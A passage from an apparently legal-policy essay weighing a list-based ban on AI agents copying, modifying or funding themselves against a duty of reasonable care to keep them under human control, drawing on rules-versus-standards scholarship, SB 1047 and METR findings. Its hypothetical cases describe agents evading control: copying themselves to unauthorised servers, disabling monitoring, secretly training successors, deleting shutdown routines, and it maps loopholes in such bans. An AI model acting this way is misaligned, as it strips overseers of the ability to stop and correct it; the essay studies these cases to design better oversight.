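That result depends on the courts getting suitable cases. Schauer warns that a concrete case can produce worse law if it doesn't represent the events that the resulting rule will cover. The first major lawsuit about an agent might well follow something like the Hugging Face breach, and a precedent based on that could be a very poor fit for an agent that sorts invoices.

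A rare disaster changes the calculation much more. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and is one percentage point more likely under the standard than under the rule. That adds $10 million to E, which is more than the $9 million lawmakers saved by not writing the rule, so the rule would be cheaper even if nobody ever needed legal advice. If the disaster is instead one percentage point more likely under the rule, perhaps because it involves an act that nobody thought to list, the rule's break-even point rises from 100 decisions to just over 211.

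The variable n counts compliance decisions, not disasters. A company makes such a decision whenever it considers deploying an agent, so n can be huge even when accidents are rare. Accidents matter separately because they lead to court cases. In the simplest version of the model that Posner describes, nobody looks up the law, and the legislature compares the cost of writing a rule with the cost of enforcing a standard after the expected number of accidents. If that number is low, the comparison favours a standard. For agents, it may well be that frequent compliance decisions favour a rule while rare accidents favour a standard.

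### Costs that only the developer knows

Kaplow assumes that compliance costs are public information. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption. Their main example is a regulator who must set one level of capital for all banks to hold. More capital makes the banking system safer, but it is cheap for some banks and expensive for others, and only each bank knows its own cost.

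The same problem could arise with a safeguard that lets an operator halt every copy of an agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safeguard is worth $5 million to the public per company, and that it costs some companies $3 million and others $9 million. A rule requiring it produces a net gain of $2 million at each low-cost company and a net loss of $4 million at each high-cost one, so it does more good than harm only if more than two-thirds of the companies have low costs. A regulator who can't tell whether the share is half or nine-tenths has a good chance of choosing the wrong rule.

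With a standard, the regulator can announce that it expects due care, infer companies' costs from what they do, and only then settle the requirement. Companies that did too little must then pay to catch up, and those that did too much have wasted money. Kotowski and his co-authors find that standards become relatively more attractive as the regulator's uncertainty about costs grows and as later adjustment gets cheaper.

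But a large company can exploit the wait. In the model, a single bank facing high adjustment costs deliberately starts with little capital, because it knows the regulator won't later force a change that costs more than it is worth. A rule prevents this because the regulator moves first. An AI laboratory could try something similar by building a popular agent without a central shut-off, then truthfully arguing that adding one now would be ruinous. A small operator couldn't do this, because its behaviour alone would hardly affect the regulator's estimate.

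This argument favours standards for the many companies that use agents and rules for the few that build the most advanced ones. Considering frequency alone would lead to almost the opposite conclusion, because the companies that use agents make far more compliance decisions than those that build them.

Relying on this too heavily would be rash. The model assumes that the regulator knows how much a precaution benefits the public, which nobody knows for safeguards against losing control of an agent. The model's standard also differs somewhat from Draft B, because it has a regulator inspect companies' early choices and order corrections. A court hearing a claim after an accident would learn about the company's costs too late to prevent that accident.

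If companies had to pay for all the harm they cause, no one would need to guess their costs, because each company would weigh the payments it expected to make against its own cost of taking precautions. But Kotowski and his colleagues point out that this fails when the harm is more than the company could pay for. A laboratory whose agent caused a billion dollars of damage might be unable to pay.

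### Bias on both sides

So far, we have assumed that everyone calculates sensibly. Korobkin asks what happens when they don't, and two of the biases he considers matter for agents.

The first is self-serving bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information in one's own favour. In one set of experiments, people received the same facts about a lawsuit, and they thought those facts favoured whichever side, plaintiff or defendant, they had been asked to play. Under Draft B, then, developers are likely to believe their own precautions are reasonable. Disputes will also reach court more often if each side expects to win.

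This bias works against the effect people usually worry about with standards, which is that cautious people who don't know where the legal limit is will stay far from it and give up useful activities. Korobkin doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger. Self-serving bias might reassure a lawmaker who mainly fears discouraging research, but it should alarm one who mainly fears an escaped agent.

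Hindsight bias leads people judging a case to overestimate how likely an event looked before it happened. If an agent escapes and does damage, a court applying Draft B may decide that the developer should have foreseen the damage, even if the precautions were sensible at the time. Under Draft A, the court mainly has to establish whether the agent copied itself, altered its weights or code, or paid for its own operation, so knowing about the damage should matter less.

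Korobkin reports that even trained and experienced decision-makers struggle to avoid hindsight bias. He suggests that they might sometimes be kept from learning the outcome, which would be difficult after a widely reported incident. An inspector who reviews a company's precautions before anything goes wrong avoids this bias because there is no outcome yet.

Clear rules also influence what people think is acceptable. In Korobkin's noise example, someone who wants to be a good neighbour may turn the stereo down to comply with the limit, but may also conclude that anything just below it is considerate. Similarly, a conscientious developer could treat Draft A as a complete account of what is dangerous and pay less attention to dangers it omits.

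### Who should have the power to decide?

Some of the strongest arguments about rules have little to do with legal fees. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) argues that people often overstate the value of certainty and predictability, and he defends rules mainly as a way of allocating power.

One of Schauer's examples is the rule that American police officers need a court order for electronic surveillance except in certain emergencies. An officer might conclude, perhaps correctly, that ignoring the requirement would do more good than harm in a particular case. Schauer would still be reluctant to give officers that choice, because some of them will misjudge. He asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that produces ten. The six may include injustices that an official free to ignore the rule would have avoided,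 but the total is still lower. Schauer concludes that whoever designs the system may reasonably withhold discretion from officials, even if each official would be right to follow their own best judgement.

This is a good reason to be nervous about Draft B. An official enforcing Draft A decides whether a listed act took place, while one enforcing Draft B decides what a company ought to have done, and that company may be a favourite of the government or one of its critics. The same concern applies to the power to suspend models that the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce. To evaluate that proposal, one would want to know how often secretaries would abuse or misjudge the power and how often a fixed trigger would fail.

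But the severity of mistakes matters as well as their number. Schauer himself weighs mistakes by multiplying their frequency by the harm they do, and six mistakes that include a catastrophe are worse than ten minor ones. He also has some sympathy for the view that people exaggerate the danger of official error and neglect the harm that results when governments do too little. If people make that mistake about AI, the case for constraining officials is weaker than it looks. Schauer thinks whether rules are desirable depends on the institution, the country and the period.

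Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, argues that both having rules and doing without them create dilemmas. One of his proposals is to let officials and citizens make rules less rigid through legitimate revision. Under Draft A, for instance, a regulator might exempt automatic backups. Schauer wouldn't grant that power automatically, but he accepts that revision by judges can help when a rule would otherwise produce intolerable results.

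Sunstein also favours rules that allocate rights without dictating outcomes, so that people can adapt them through private agreements. A law could give the owner of every computer the right to decide which agents run on it. That would deal with much unwanted copying, but it would do little for people outside the agreement. If an agent rents servers from a consenting owner, the agent's developer may still be unable to stop it.

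Sunstein does not oppose rules in general. *Problems with Minimalism* (2006) criticises a judicial preference for narrow rulings tied closely to the facts of each case. Such rulings leave other people with heavy burdens of decision and may produce more errors. In the formula's terms, a court that avoids stating a general rule leaves a higher c for everyone who comes after it.

Political values may explain some of the disagreement. In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), Kennedy argues that individualist rhetoric in private law tends to go with support for rules, and altruist rhetoric with support for standards. Roughly, an individualist wants to know the limit and be free up to it, while an altruist thinks people owe each other consideration even where no limit has been set. Draft A and Draft B fit this pattern quite well, since Draft A leaves developers alone if they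 avoid the listed acts, while Draft B requires them to take care.

The current politics of AI fit less well. Ro Khanna, whose planned bill is the closest American proposal to Draft A, is a progressive Democrat who wants to restrain AI companies. It seems more useful to look for political values in E. Somebody has to decide how to compare the loss of a useful medical tool with a small chance of mass death, and who should bear the risk of getting it wrong, before the formula can include those judgments.

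### Putting agents into the formula

The case for rules is strongest for ordinary deployments. Suppose 5,000 companies each need to know once whether their agent may start extra copies to handle a busy period. Under the invented numbers used earlier, the rule costs $60 million in total and the standard $501 million. Even the outdated rule costs only $310 million. A standard would make sense only if the companies differed a great deal.

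Far fewer companies develop the most advanced models. If ten of them each made three such decisions, the rule would cost $10.3 million and the standard $4 million. Kaplow's argument would then favour a standard, but these companies are also best placed to influence a standard by what they build first.

Rapid technical change favours standards. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to justify one year and cheap enough the next. A duty to install cost-justified devices covers both years, while a rule about that device would need rewriting. If lawmakers had to redo the $10 million rule every year for five years, at full cost each time, it would break even at about 545 decisions over the period instead of 100. Jonas Schuett and his co-authors suggest starting with broad principles and moving towards rules as regulators learn more.

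The effect of change on rules is easy to exaggerate. Legal advice about a standard also goes out of date, because what counts as reasonable care changes with the available safeguards. Rules also age at different rates. A compute threshold becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, but a ban on an agent copying itself might last longer because it doesn't depend on such a number.

For catastrophic events, E can outweigh everything else, and it is also what people know least about. Suppose one expert thinks that a standard adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a $1 billion disaster, and another thinks it adds ten points. The added expected loss is $1 million by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. The standard saves $9 million in drafting, which is more than the first loss but far less than the second. A third expert might think that the rule is riskier, because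 a novel disaster is the kind most likely to involve something missing from the rule's list.

Posner objects that Kaplow's model requires far more information than legislatures have. They could commission studies to get it, but they would first need to know whether the studies were worth the money, and finding that out might take another study, which he sees as an infinite regress. If a legislature did learn enough to apply the model properly, Posner argues, it would probably also know enough to write the rule. In practice, he says, legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws. That seems true of the AI bills, several of which share nearly the same threshold for deaths and damage.

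His objection is strong against anyone who claims to have calculated the right answer, but weaker against using the formula to find out which facts matter. A legislator can know that routine deployments are common, that disasters are rare and that the technology is changing quickly without knowing the correct technical limit on replication. Those facts are enough to support clear rules for routine uses of agents. For dangerous uses, lawmakers should care much more about which form is less likely to miss a disaster than about saving a few million dollars on drafting or legal advice.

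## What would bans on replication, self-modification and self-funding catch and miss?

Draft A would ban several things companies might want ordinary AI agents to do, and would permit some acts that could put an agent beyond anyone's control. It bars an agent from copying itself, changing its own weights or code, or funding its own operation, but these acts are only proxies for what lawmakers care about, which is whether people can still direct, correct and stop the agent.

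### Draft A on twelve cases

The table reads Draft A literally, as a cautious company lawyer would.

| Power | Case | Do the words cover it? | Does it threaten human control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | A cloud service starts a second instance of an agent to meet demand | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Replication | An agent backs itself up on its owner's server and runs the backup to check that it works | Yes | No | Over-inclusive |
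| Replication | An agent copies itself to a server it has no permission to use | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Replication | An outsider installs a copy because the agent asked for one | No | Yes | Under-inclusive |
| Self-modification | An agent runs a fine-tuning job on itself, which its developer has approved and will test | Yes | No | Over-inclusive |
| Self-modification | An agent edits its memory file | No | Sometimes | Depends on the edit |
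| Self-modification | An agent removes its own logging by switching off a separate monitoring program | No | Yes | Under-inclusive |
| Self-modification | An agent trains a successor without its developer's knowledge | No | Yes | Under-inclusive |
| Self-funding | A trading agent pays its cloud bill from its profits, with its owner's consent | Yes | No | Over-inclusive |
| Self-funding | An agent sells services and pays for hosting that nobody responsible for it knows about | Yes | Yes | Correct |
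| Self-funding | A sponsor donates computing power to an agent behind its owner's back | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Self-funding | An agent pays for its hosting from a fixed monthly budget set by its owner | Yes | No | Over-inclusive |

Draft A correctly bans three dangerous acts, wrongly bans four harmless ones and wrongly permits three dangerous ones. The other two cases have no clear answer. A different dozen cases would give different totals, so these can't be read as an error rate. In practice, harmless acts would probably be much more common than dangerous ones. Most of Draft A's errors would then be needless bans, though the few dangerous acts it missed might cause most of the harm.

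Some of the answers depend on engineering details that have little to do with safety. If the cloud company's own software starts the second instance, the agent has created nothing. But an agent includes the software around its model, so if the operator builds the same scaling function into that software, the agent has copied itself. Two companies could offer customers an identical service, one legally and one illegally, because their programmers put the scaling code in different places. The logging case has the same problem, since Draft A would cover the removal of the logging if it were part of the agent's own code.

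A ban on self-modification is hard to apply to memory files, such as notes that an agent rereads at the start of each session. Adding a customer's delivery address to the notes is harmless, but adding an instruction to ignore shutdown requests could change what the agent does as much as retraining it would, without altering its weights or code.

Whether the ban on self-funding covers the sponsor and the fixed budget depends on the word "obtains". If an agent obtains computing power by accepting a gift, it presumably also obtains money by accepting an allowance. A court could read "obtains" as "earns", which would make the budget legal, but Draft A would then miss the sponsor.

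### Adding "without authorisation"

An obvious fix is to ban the three acts only when an agent does them without authorisation. This removes all four over-inclusive results, because the owner or developer agreed to the backup, the fine-tuning, the cloud payments and the budget. It also no longer matters who started the second instance, since the operator wanted it.

Adding a condition can only narrow a ban, so the three dangerous acts that Draft A permits (the outsider's copy, the disabled monitoring program and the secret successor) remain legal after the repair.

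It may also create new gaps, depending on whose authorisation counts. The sponsor agreed to let the agent use the donated computing power, and the company hosting the secret agent agreed to sell it server time. If anyone's consent is enough, both acts become legal, and the law misses five dangerous acts instead of three. Requiring the operator's consent would keep the number at three.

But a careless operator might authorise an agent in advance to make any change to its code that improves its test scores, and the agent might then delete its shutdown routine because the routine slows it down. The original Draft A bans that change, but the amended version permits it unless a court decides that such a broad authorisation doesn't count. Lawmakers could require "specific and informed" authorisation, but someone would then have to decide how specific and how informed it must be, which would make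 that part of the rule a standard.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1984, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization". Winter and Bullock explain in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* that a literal reading would cover people who break a website's terms of service or use a work computer for personal reasons against company policy. Courts narrowed the law only after prosecutors had charged people for both kinds of conduct.

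The amended Draft A could repeat that mistake. A cloud company's terms might allow each customer one free instance, and an agent might start a second on its owner's instructions. The copy would then have the owner's authorisation but not the cloud company's. Breaking the terms may justify closing the account, but it doesn't mean anyone has lost control of the agent.

### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

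Winter and Bullock call this kind of failure governance misspecification, in which a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrow the idea from AI safety research. In a well-known example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in the game CoastRunners but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to set up. The agent learned to score more by driving in tight circles to collect power-ups, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire.

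Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars is probably the best warning for Draft A. Legislators wanted to regulate fully autonomous cars, but they defined them partly by the use of artificial intelligence and sensors to drive "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon noticed that this included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed definition. Similarly, the drafter of a replication ban is presumably picturing an escaped agent, but the words "creates a running copy of itself" also describe a routine backup.

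The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in the opposite direction, by covering too little. Congress expected digital audio tape to become standard in homes and wrote detailed rules for it, including royalties on recording equipment. But the Act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded music stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the device copied files from a hard drive. The court recognised that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Draft A's reference to weights could become obsolete in the same way if agents come to learn mostly through memory files.

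Other proxies work at first but later stop working. In 1991, American export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. By 2000, officials had raised the threshold six times, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the threshold no longer had much to do with national security, but it stayed in force until 2006.

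Winter and Bullock chose these laws as examples of failure, so these cases can't show how often rules for new technology go wrong. But they illustrate two mistakes to look for, and Draft A is vulnerable to both. The Nevada legislators described a feature that harmless machines shared, and Congress in 1992 tied its law to a technology that few people ended up using.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) argues that the technical properties of general-purpose AI, such as a model's size, are often poor proxies for harm. People can use the same model to write children's stories, draft contracts or screen job applicants, and these uses carry different risks even though the model's technical properties are the same. The paper therefore recommends regulating uses and impacts and relying on technical proxies sparingly.

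That advice applies less well to loss of control, which could happen whether an agent was writing stories or screening applicants. An agent copying itself to an unauthorised server is also a much closer proxy for that danger than the size of a model. The proxies in Draft A are better than a compute threshold, but they are badly described.

### Trying the remedies on Draft A

Winter and Bullock's simplest remedy is to use fewer proxies and state the purpose directly. America's main antitrust statute does this by declaring illegal any contract or combination "in restraint of trade". For agents, it would mean replacing Draft A with something like Draft B. They don't recommend this everywhere. A ban on vehicles in a park is easier to follow than a ban on unreasonably annoying or endangering visitors, and it leaves officials less room for error.

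A purpose clause is a milder change. Draft A could begin by stating that it aims to preserve people's ability to direct, correct and stop agents, and that courts must read every provision accordingly. A court might then exempt the backup and the fixed budget, and treat the separate monitoring program as part of the agent's code. It would have more trouble describing a successor's weights as the agent's "own". The clause would also make the law harder to predict, because a company that wanted to run a backup would have to consider both the wording and how a court would view the purpose. Winter and Bullock think the flexibility is worth having for AI, though they acknowledge there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work.

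They also recommend regular reviews and faster updates. Agencies often treat reviews as a formality, and American rulemaking normally involves public consultation and a 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. But agencies can move faster when they want to. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply. A year later, the department announced a new rule covering the modified chips and brought it into force within a week.

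A week might be fast enough for chips, which companies have to manufacture and ship. But the gap had been open for a year, and an agent that found a similar gap in Draft A could use it without manufacturing or shipping anything. Updating rules works better for removing needless bans. A regulator could exempt backups soon after the first complaints, and the delay would cost money but wouldn't put control at risk.

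### Banning self-improvement when AI already does AI research

Draft A's gap for successor models is the hardest to close because AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. If Claude writes the training code for a new model, it doesn't change its own weights or code, so Draft A wouldn't apply.

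Many lawmakers who want to restrict self-modification are worried about recursive self-improvement, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* (2026), Khanna describes "AI that can train itself" and says nobody can build it yet.

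The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much broader. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it. It instead forbids systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The article argues that this would outlaw today's leading systems, and points out that the sponsors said in their own press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI.

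Khanna supports that bill and has said it would specifically target self-improving AI, which he thinks doesn't exist yet. But the bill's sponsors have described current models in terms that would make them illegal. Developers could face criminal penalties, so they would need to know which view is correct.

Reason's reading of the ban's wording is convincing, but it doesn't prove that the ban is over-inclusive. That depends on whether today's research assistants threaten human control. The bill also pauses advanced AI development, so its sponsors may well intend to stop the work these assistants do.

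The best evidence about current practice comes from a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's estimate of that share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers instead of working autonomously. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

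Going by METR's findings, a ban limited to AI that builds its successor with no human involvement would cover nothing at Anthropic today. It might never cover anything if one employee clicked "approve" before each training run. A ban on greatly accelerating AI research would probably cover Anthropic's whole research operation, and might also cover a student who asks a coding assistant to fix a training script.

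Lawmakers could set a numerical limit between these extremes, but the available measurements disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A benchmark index suggested that progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a law forbade more than doubling the pace of research, Anthropic would be far over the limit according to the polls and just under it according to the benchmark estimate, though the confidence interval includes values on both sides of the limit.

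There is still a serious case for a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement threatened to outpace people's ability to control AI. If models improve twice as fast and safety tests take as long as before, testers have half as much time to deal with each advance. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress within a year, although it was not confident. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If experts tend to notice acceleration late, a law that applies only after full automation is proven could also come too late.

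Khanna makes a similar argument for acting before companies have the capability. He wants the United States and China to agree on a verifiable treaty, and argues that Beijing also has reason to fear losing control of its models. Without such a treaty, a ban might slow American companies while others continued. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the risk of losing "the race to China" as a reason not to rush into regulation.

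A broad ban would also stop some useful research. The same AI assistance that helps a laboratory train a stronger model can help it find bugs, test safeguards or study why models misbehave. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, the loss could be considerable.

Much of the difficulty comes from using one ban both to keep people able to stop each new model and to slow AI progress. For the first purpose, lawmakers could forbid an agent from starting a training run unless a named person has approved it. This would cover the secret successor in the table without restricting research assistants. It would do little to slow AI progress, because Anthropic's managers could approve every run. A limit on how much AI a company may use in its research would address speed more directly, but nobody yet has a good way to measure that use.

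### The precursor argument from arms control

Supporters of enumerated bans cite arms control as evidence that a list can work. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence that define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. If a ban takes effect only when extinction occurs, nobody will be left to enforce it. The post argues that ordinary law can tolerate vague definitions because society survives a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter.

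The post argues that the law should ban concrete precursors instead, as it says nuclear treaties have done. Its examples are nuclear tests of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. It gives autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as illustrations of possible equivalents for AI, not as formal proposals.

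"Banned" is too strong for some of those examples. The plutonium and uranium figures guide international inspectors who check for missing material, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. The examples still support the main point that governments can agree to watch for something measurable well before a catastrophe. The objection to waiting for extinction is weaker against Draft B, which requires reasonable care from the start.

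Eight kilograms of plutonium is a useful figure because it is roughly what someone might need for a bomb. Inspectors can weigh it, and nobody can duplicate it by copying a file. But no one knows how many copies of an AI agent, or how large a change to its weights, would make people lose control of it.

It isn't even obvious what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI agents, points out that what looks like a single agent is often several running instances based on more than one model, and that AIs can copy, split and merge. Suppose an agent sends its memory file and software to another computer, which uses the same commercially hosted model. There is now a second agent, although nobody has copied any weights. If the second agent also rewrites half of its instructions, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a copy.

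For replication, a drafter could avoid the question of identity by regulating where models run. The operator would keep a list of permitted machines, and the law would forbid an agent to cause any AI model to run on a machine outside it. An inspector could compare the list with the machines in use. The backup and the extra instance would be legal on listed machines, and the ban would cover the unauthorised server. It would also apply when an agent asks an outsider to install a copy there, because the request causes the installation. This test is slightly less precise than weighing plutonium, since "cause" leaves room for argument, but it fits the danger much better than Draft A does.

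Self-modification is harder to define usefully. A ban on every change to a model's weights could be very precise, because a digital fingerprint of the weights file will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single number in it. But the ban would treat approved fine-tuning the same as the removal of a safeguard. A narrower ban on altering listed safeguards, such as logging and shutdown controls, would fit better, provided that the developer had identified the important ones.

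The most promising test for self-funding may be whether the operator can stop the payments. A law could forbid an agent to pay for computing from any account its operator cannot freeze. That would permit the trading agent and the fixed budget, if their owners kept access to the accounts, and would forbid the secret hosting. It would miss donated computing power because no money changes hands, but the list of permitted machines would cover that if the donor's computers weren't on it.

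### Companies run by AI

Some legal scholars want agents to have money. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), that people would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its AIs could do business without continuous human oversight.

The proposal is meant to identify who is responsible when an agent causes harm. An A-corp would connect each action to a human owner. It would also own the resources its AIs need, which would give them a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. According to the article, A-corps would likely settle into lasting entities with consistent goals and would respond to the threat of having to pay damages.

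An A-corp that earned money and rented servers for the AIs running it would probably break Draft A's ban on self-funding. A lawyer could argue that the money belonged to the company, not to any agent. If a court accepted that argument, almost anyone could make self-funding legal by registering a company. If the court rejected it, the ban would rule out A-corps, which were proposed to make agents more accountable.

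An A-corp could also be legally accountable without being under its owner's control. A victim could identify the owner and sue the company, yet the owner might be unable to stop the AIs that ran it. A legislature that wanted to permit A-corps while limiting uncontrolled autonomy could require that a human owner be able to freeze the company's accounts and shut down its servers at any time. The AIs could still earn their own running costs under this rule.

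## What would a duty to prevent uncontrolled autonomy demand of a developer?

Draft A lets an agent switch off a separate monitoring program because that act isn't on its list of prohibited acts. Instead of a list, Draft B imposes a duty to take reasonable care to keep agents under effective human control, so a developer that left the monitoring program unprotected would probably be in breach. The drawback is that each developer has to work out for itself what the law requires. This is easy for a company whose agent has no off switch, but much harder for one that has an off switch, logs and a testing team and must decide whether it also needs staff watching the agent overnight.

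### Who owes the duty?

Draft B binds both developers and operators. Suppose a travel agency rents a booking agent from an AI company. The AI company trained the model and tested whether it resists being shut down, while the travel agency gave it a credit card and access to the agency's email. If the agent starts opening accounts that nobody knows about, the agency can cancel the card and the AI company can stop running the model. A court would probably expect each to take care over what it controls. It would be less clear whether the agency could rely on the AI company's tests, or which of them should have kept the logs.

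California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that came close to creating a duty like this, mostly avoided the question by placing its duty of care on developers alone. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, defines a developer as someone who trains a very large model or spends more than $10 million fine-tuning one. The travel agency would therefore have had no duty under the bill, even if it had given the agent unlimited credit.

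Developers that publish their model's weights raise a harder problem, because they cannot switch off other people's copies. SB 1047 required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the models and copies it controlled. Draft B has no such limit, so a court might find that publishing the weights was itself careless. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight industry and policy groups quoted members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users do with their products. That expectation does seem unreasonable, but neither SB 1047 nor Draft B requires complete control.

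### What could "effective human control" mean?

At a minimum, somebody must be able to stop the agent. Stopping one copy does little good if four others are running elsewhere, and a shutdown that takes an hour may be useless against an agent that can empty an account in a minute. A shutdown can also do damage. SB 1047 required developers to be able to act "promptly", but also to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. For an agent that balances an electricity grid, effective control might mean handing the work to human operators over ten minutes instead of cutting power to its servers.

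Control also includes being able to correct the agent. If an operator tells a purchasing agent to stop using a supplier and the agent finds the same supplier under another name, the operator can still switch the agent off but cannot direct it. A court might accept that as effective control over an agent that orders stationery but not over one that orders chemicals.

Neither ability helps if nobody knows what the agent is doing. If an agent takes 20,000 actions a day and an employee has time to check 200, the employee sees only 1% of them. Having software pick out the 200 most suspicious actions may provide good oversight, but the quality of human control then depends on the software. Draft B doesn't specify whether this counts as enough human control.

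The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published by Just Security, points out that another article requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that the system that best meets those requirements may be one that people cannot effectively oversee. The Act leaves that conflict to technical standards, and the bodies writing them missed their August 2025 deadline.

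### What "reasonable care" adds

Without the words "reasonable care", Draft B would require developers and operators to prevent any loss of control and would make them liable whenever an agent escaped, which lawyers call strict liability. Suppose an agent escapes through a flaw in a cloud company's software that no expert knew about. The developer would have to pay for the damage under strict liability, however careful it was, but under Draft B as written it pays only if it failed to do something it should have done.

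The duty of care also applies when no harm occurs. A developer that skips its safety tests breaches Draft B even if nobody suffers any damage, whereas strict liability for harm would give nobody a claim against it.

To decide what a reasonable developer would have done, a court would probably start with what the developer could have foreseen. The developer need not have predicted the exact sequence of events. In 2022, a developer might honestly have said that it had never imagined an agent breaking out of a test, but it could hardly say so after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

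The court would then compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it was likely to avoid. The American judge Learned Hand set out this test in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. In Hand's version, an owner is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

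Suppose a central shut-off that cancels an agent's access to every machine costs $2 million a year. Without it, the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. The shut-off reduces the chance to 0.4% and the expected loss to $2 million. Spending $2 million a year thus avoids $3 million of expected loss, and a developer that leaves the shut-off out has probably failed to take reasonable care.

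The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If the shut-off reduced the chance of disaster only to 0.7%, it would avoid just $1.5 million in expected losses, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by waiting, because over a hundred years of running the agent, one would expect one disaster without the shut-off and either 0.4 or 0.7 of a disaster with it. The court would have to rely on experts, who might disagree by more than the difference that decides the case.

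Partly for that reason, custom matters a lot. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand's court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Jurors seem to be more forgiving. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) cites research showing that they give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. If so, an AI developer's best defence before a jury may be that its competitors also lacked a central shut-off.

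Courts and regulators can also consult technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. If a developer promised to test every new agent for resistance to shutdown and then skipped the test, the failure would be clear without a theory of reasonable care. But a company can reduce its risk of being faulted for a broken promise by promising very little.

### SB 1047

SB 1047's general duty changed as the bill moved through the legislature. Amendments shown on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site, changed the test from whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to whether it could "provide reasonable assurance". The final bill required "reasonable care", which is considerably weaker because a developer can take reasonable care and still be unable to assure anyone that its model is safe.

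The final duty was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person would have committed a serious crime by doing the same thing. The bill also forbade developers to release a model that posed such a risk.

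It then told courts what to consider. Four factors were "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks

These four factors made the duty more predictable than Draft B, which has none. But they did not create a safe harbour, because a developer could do well on all four and still lose.

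Opponents said developers could not know what the bill required. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned of "a huge gray zone" that would paralyse many teams. In Fortune (2024), Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of an AI company, objected to a small unelected board "implementing vague safety standards on a whim".

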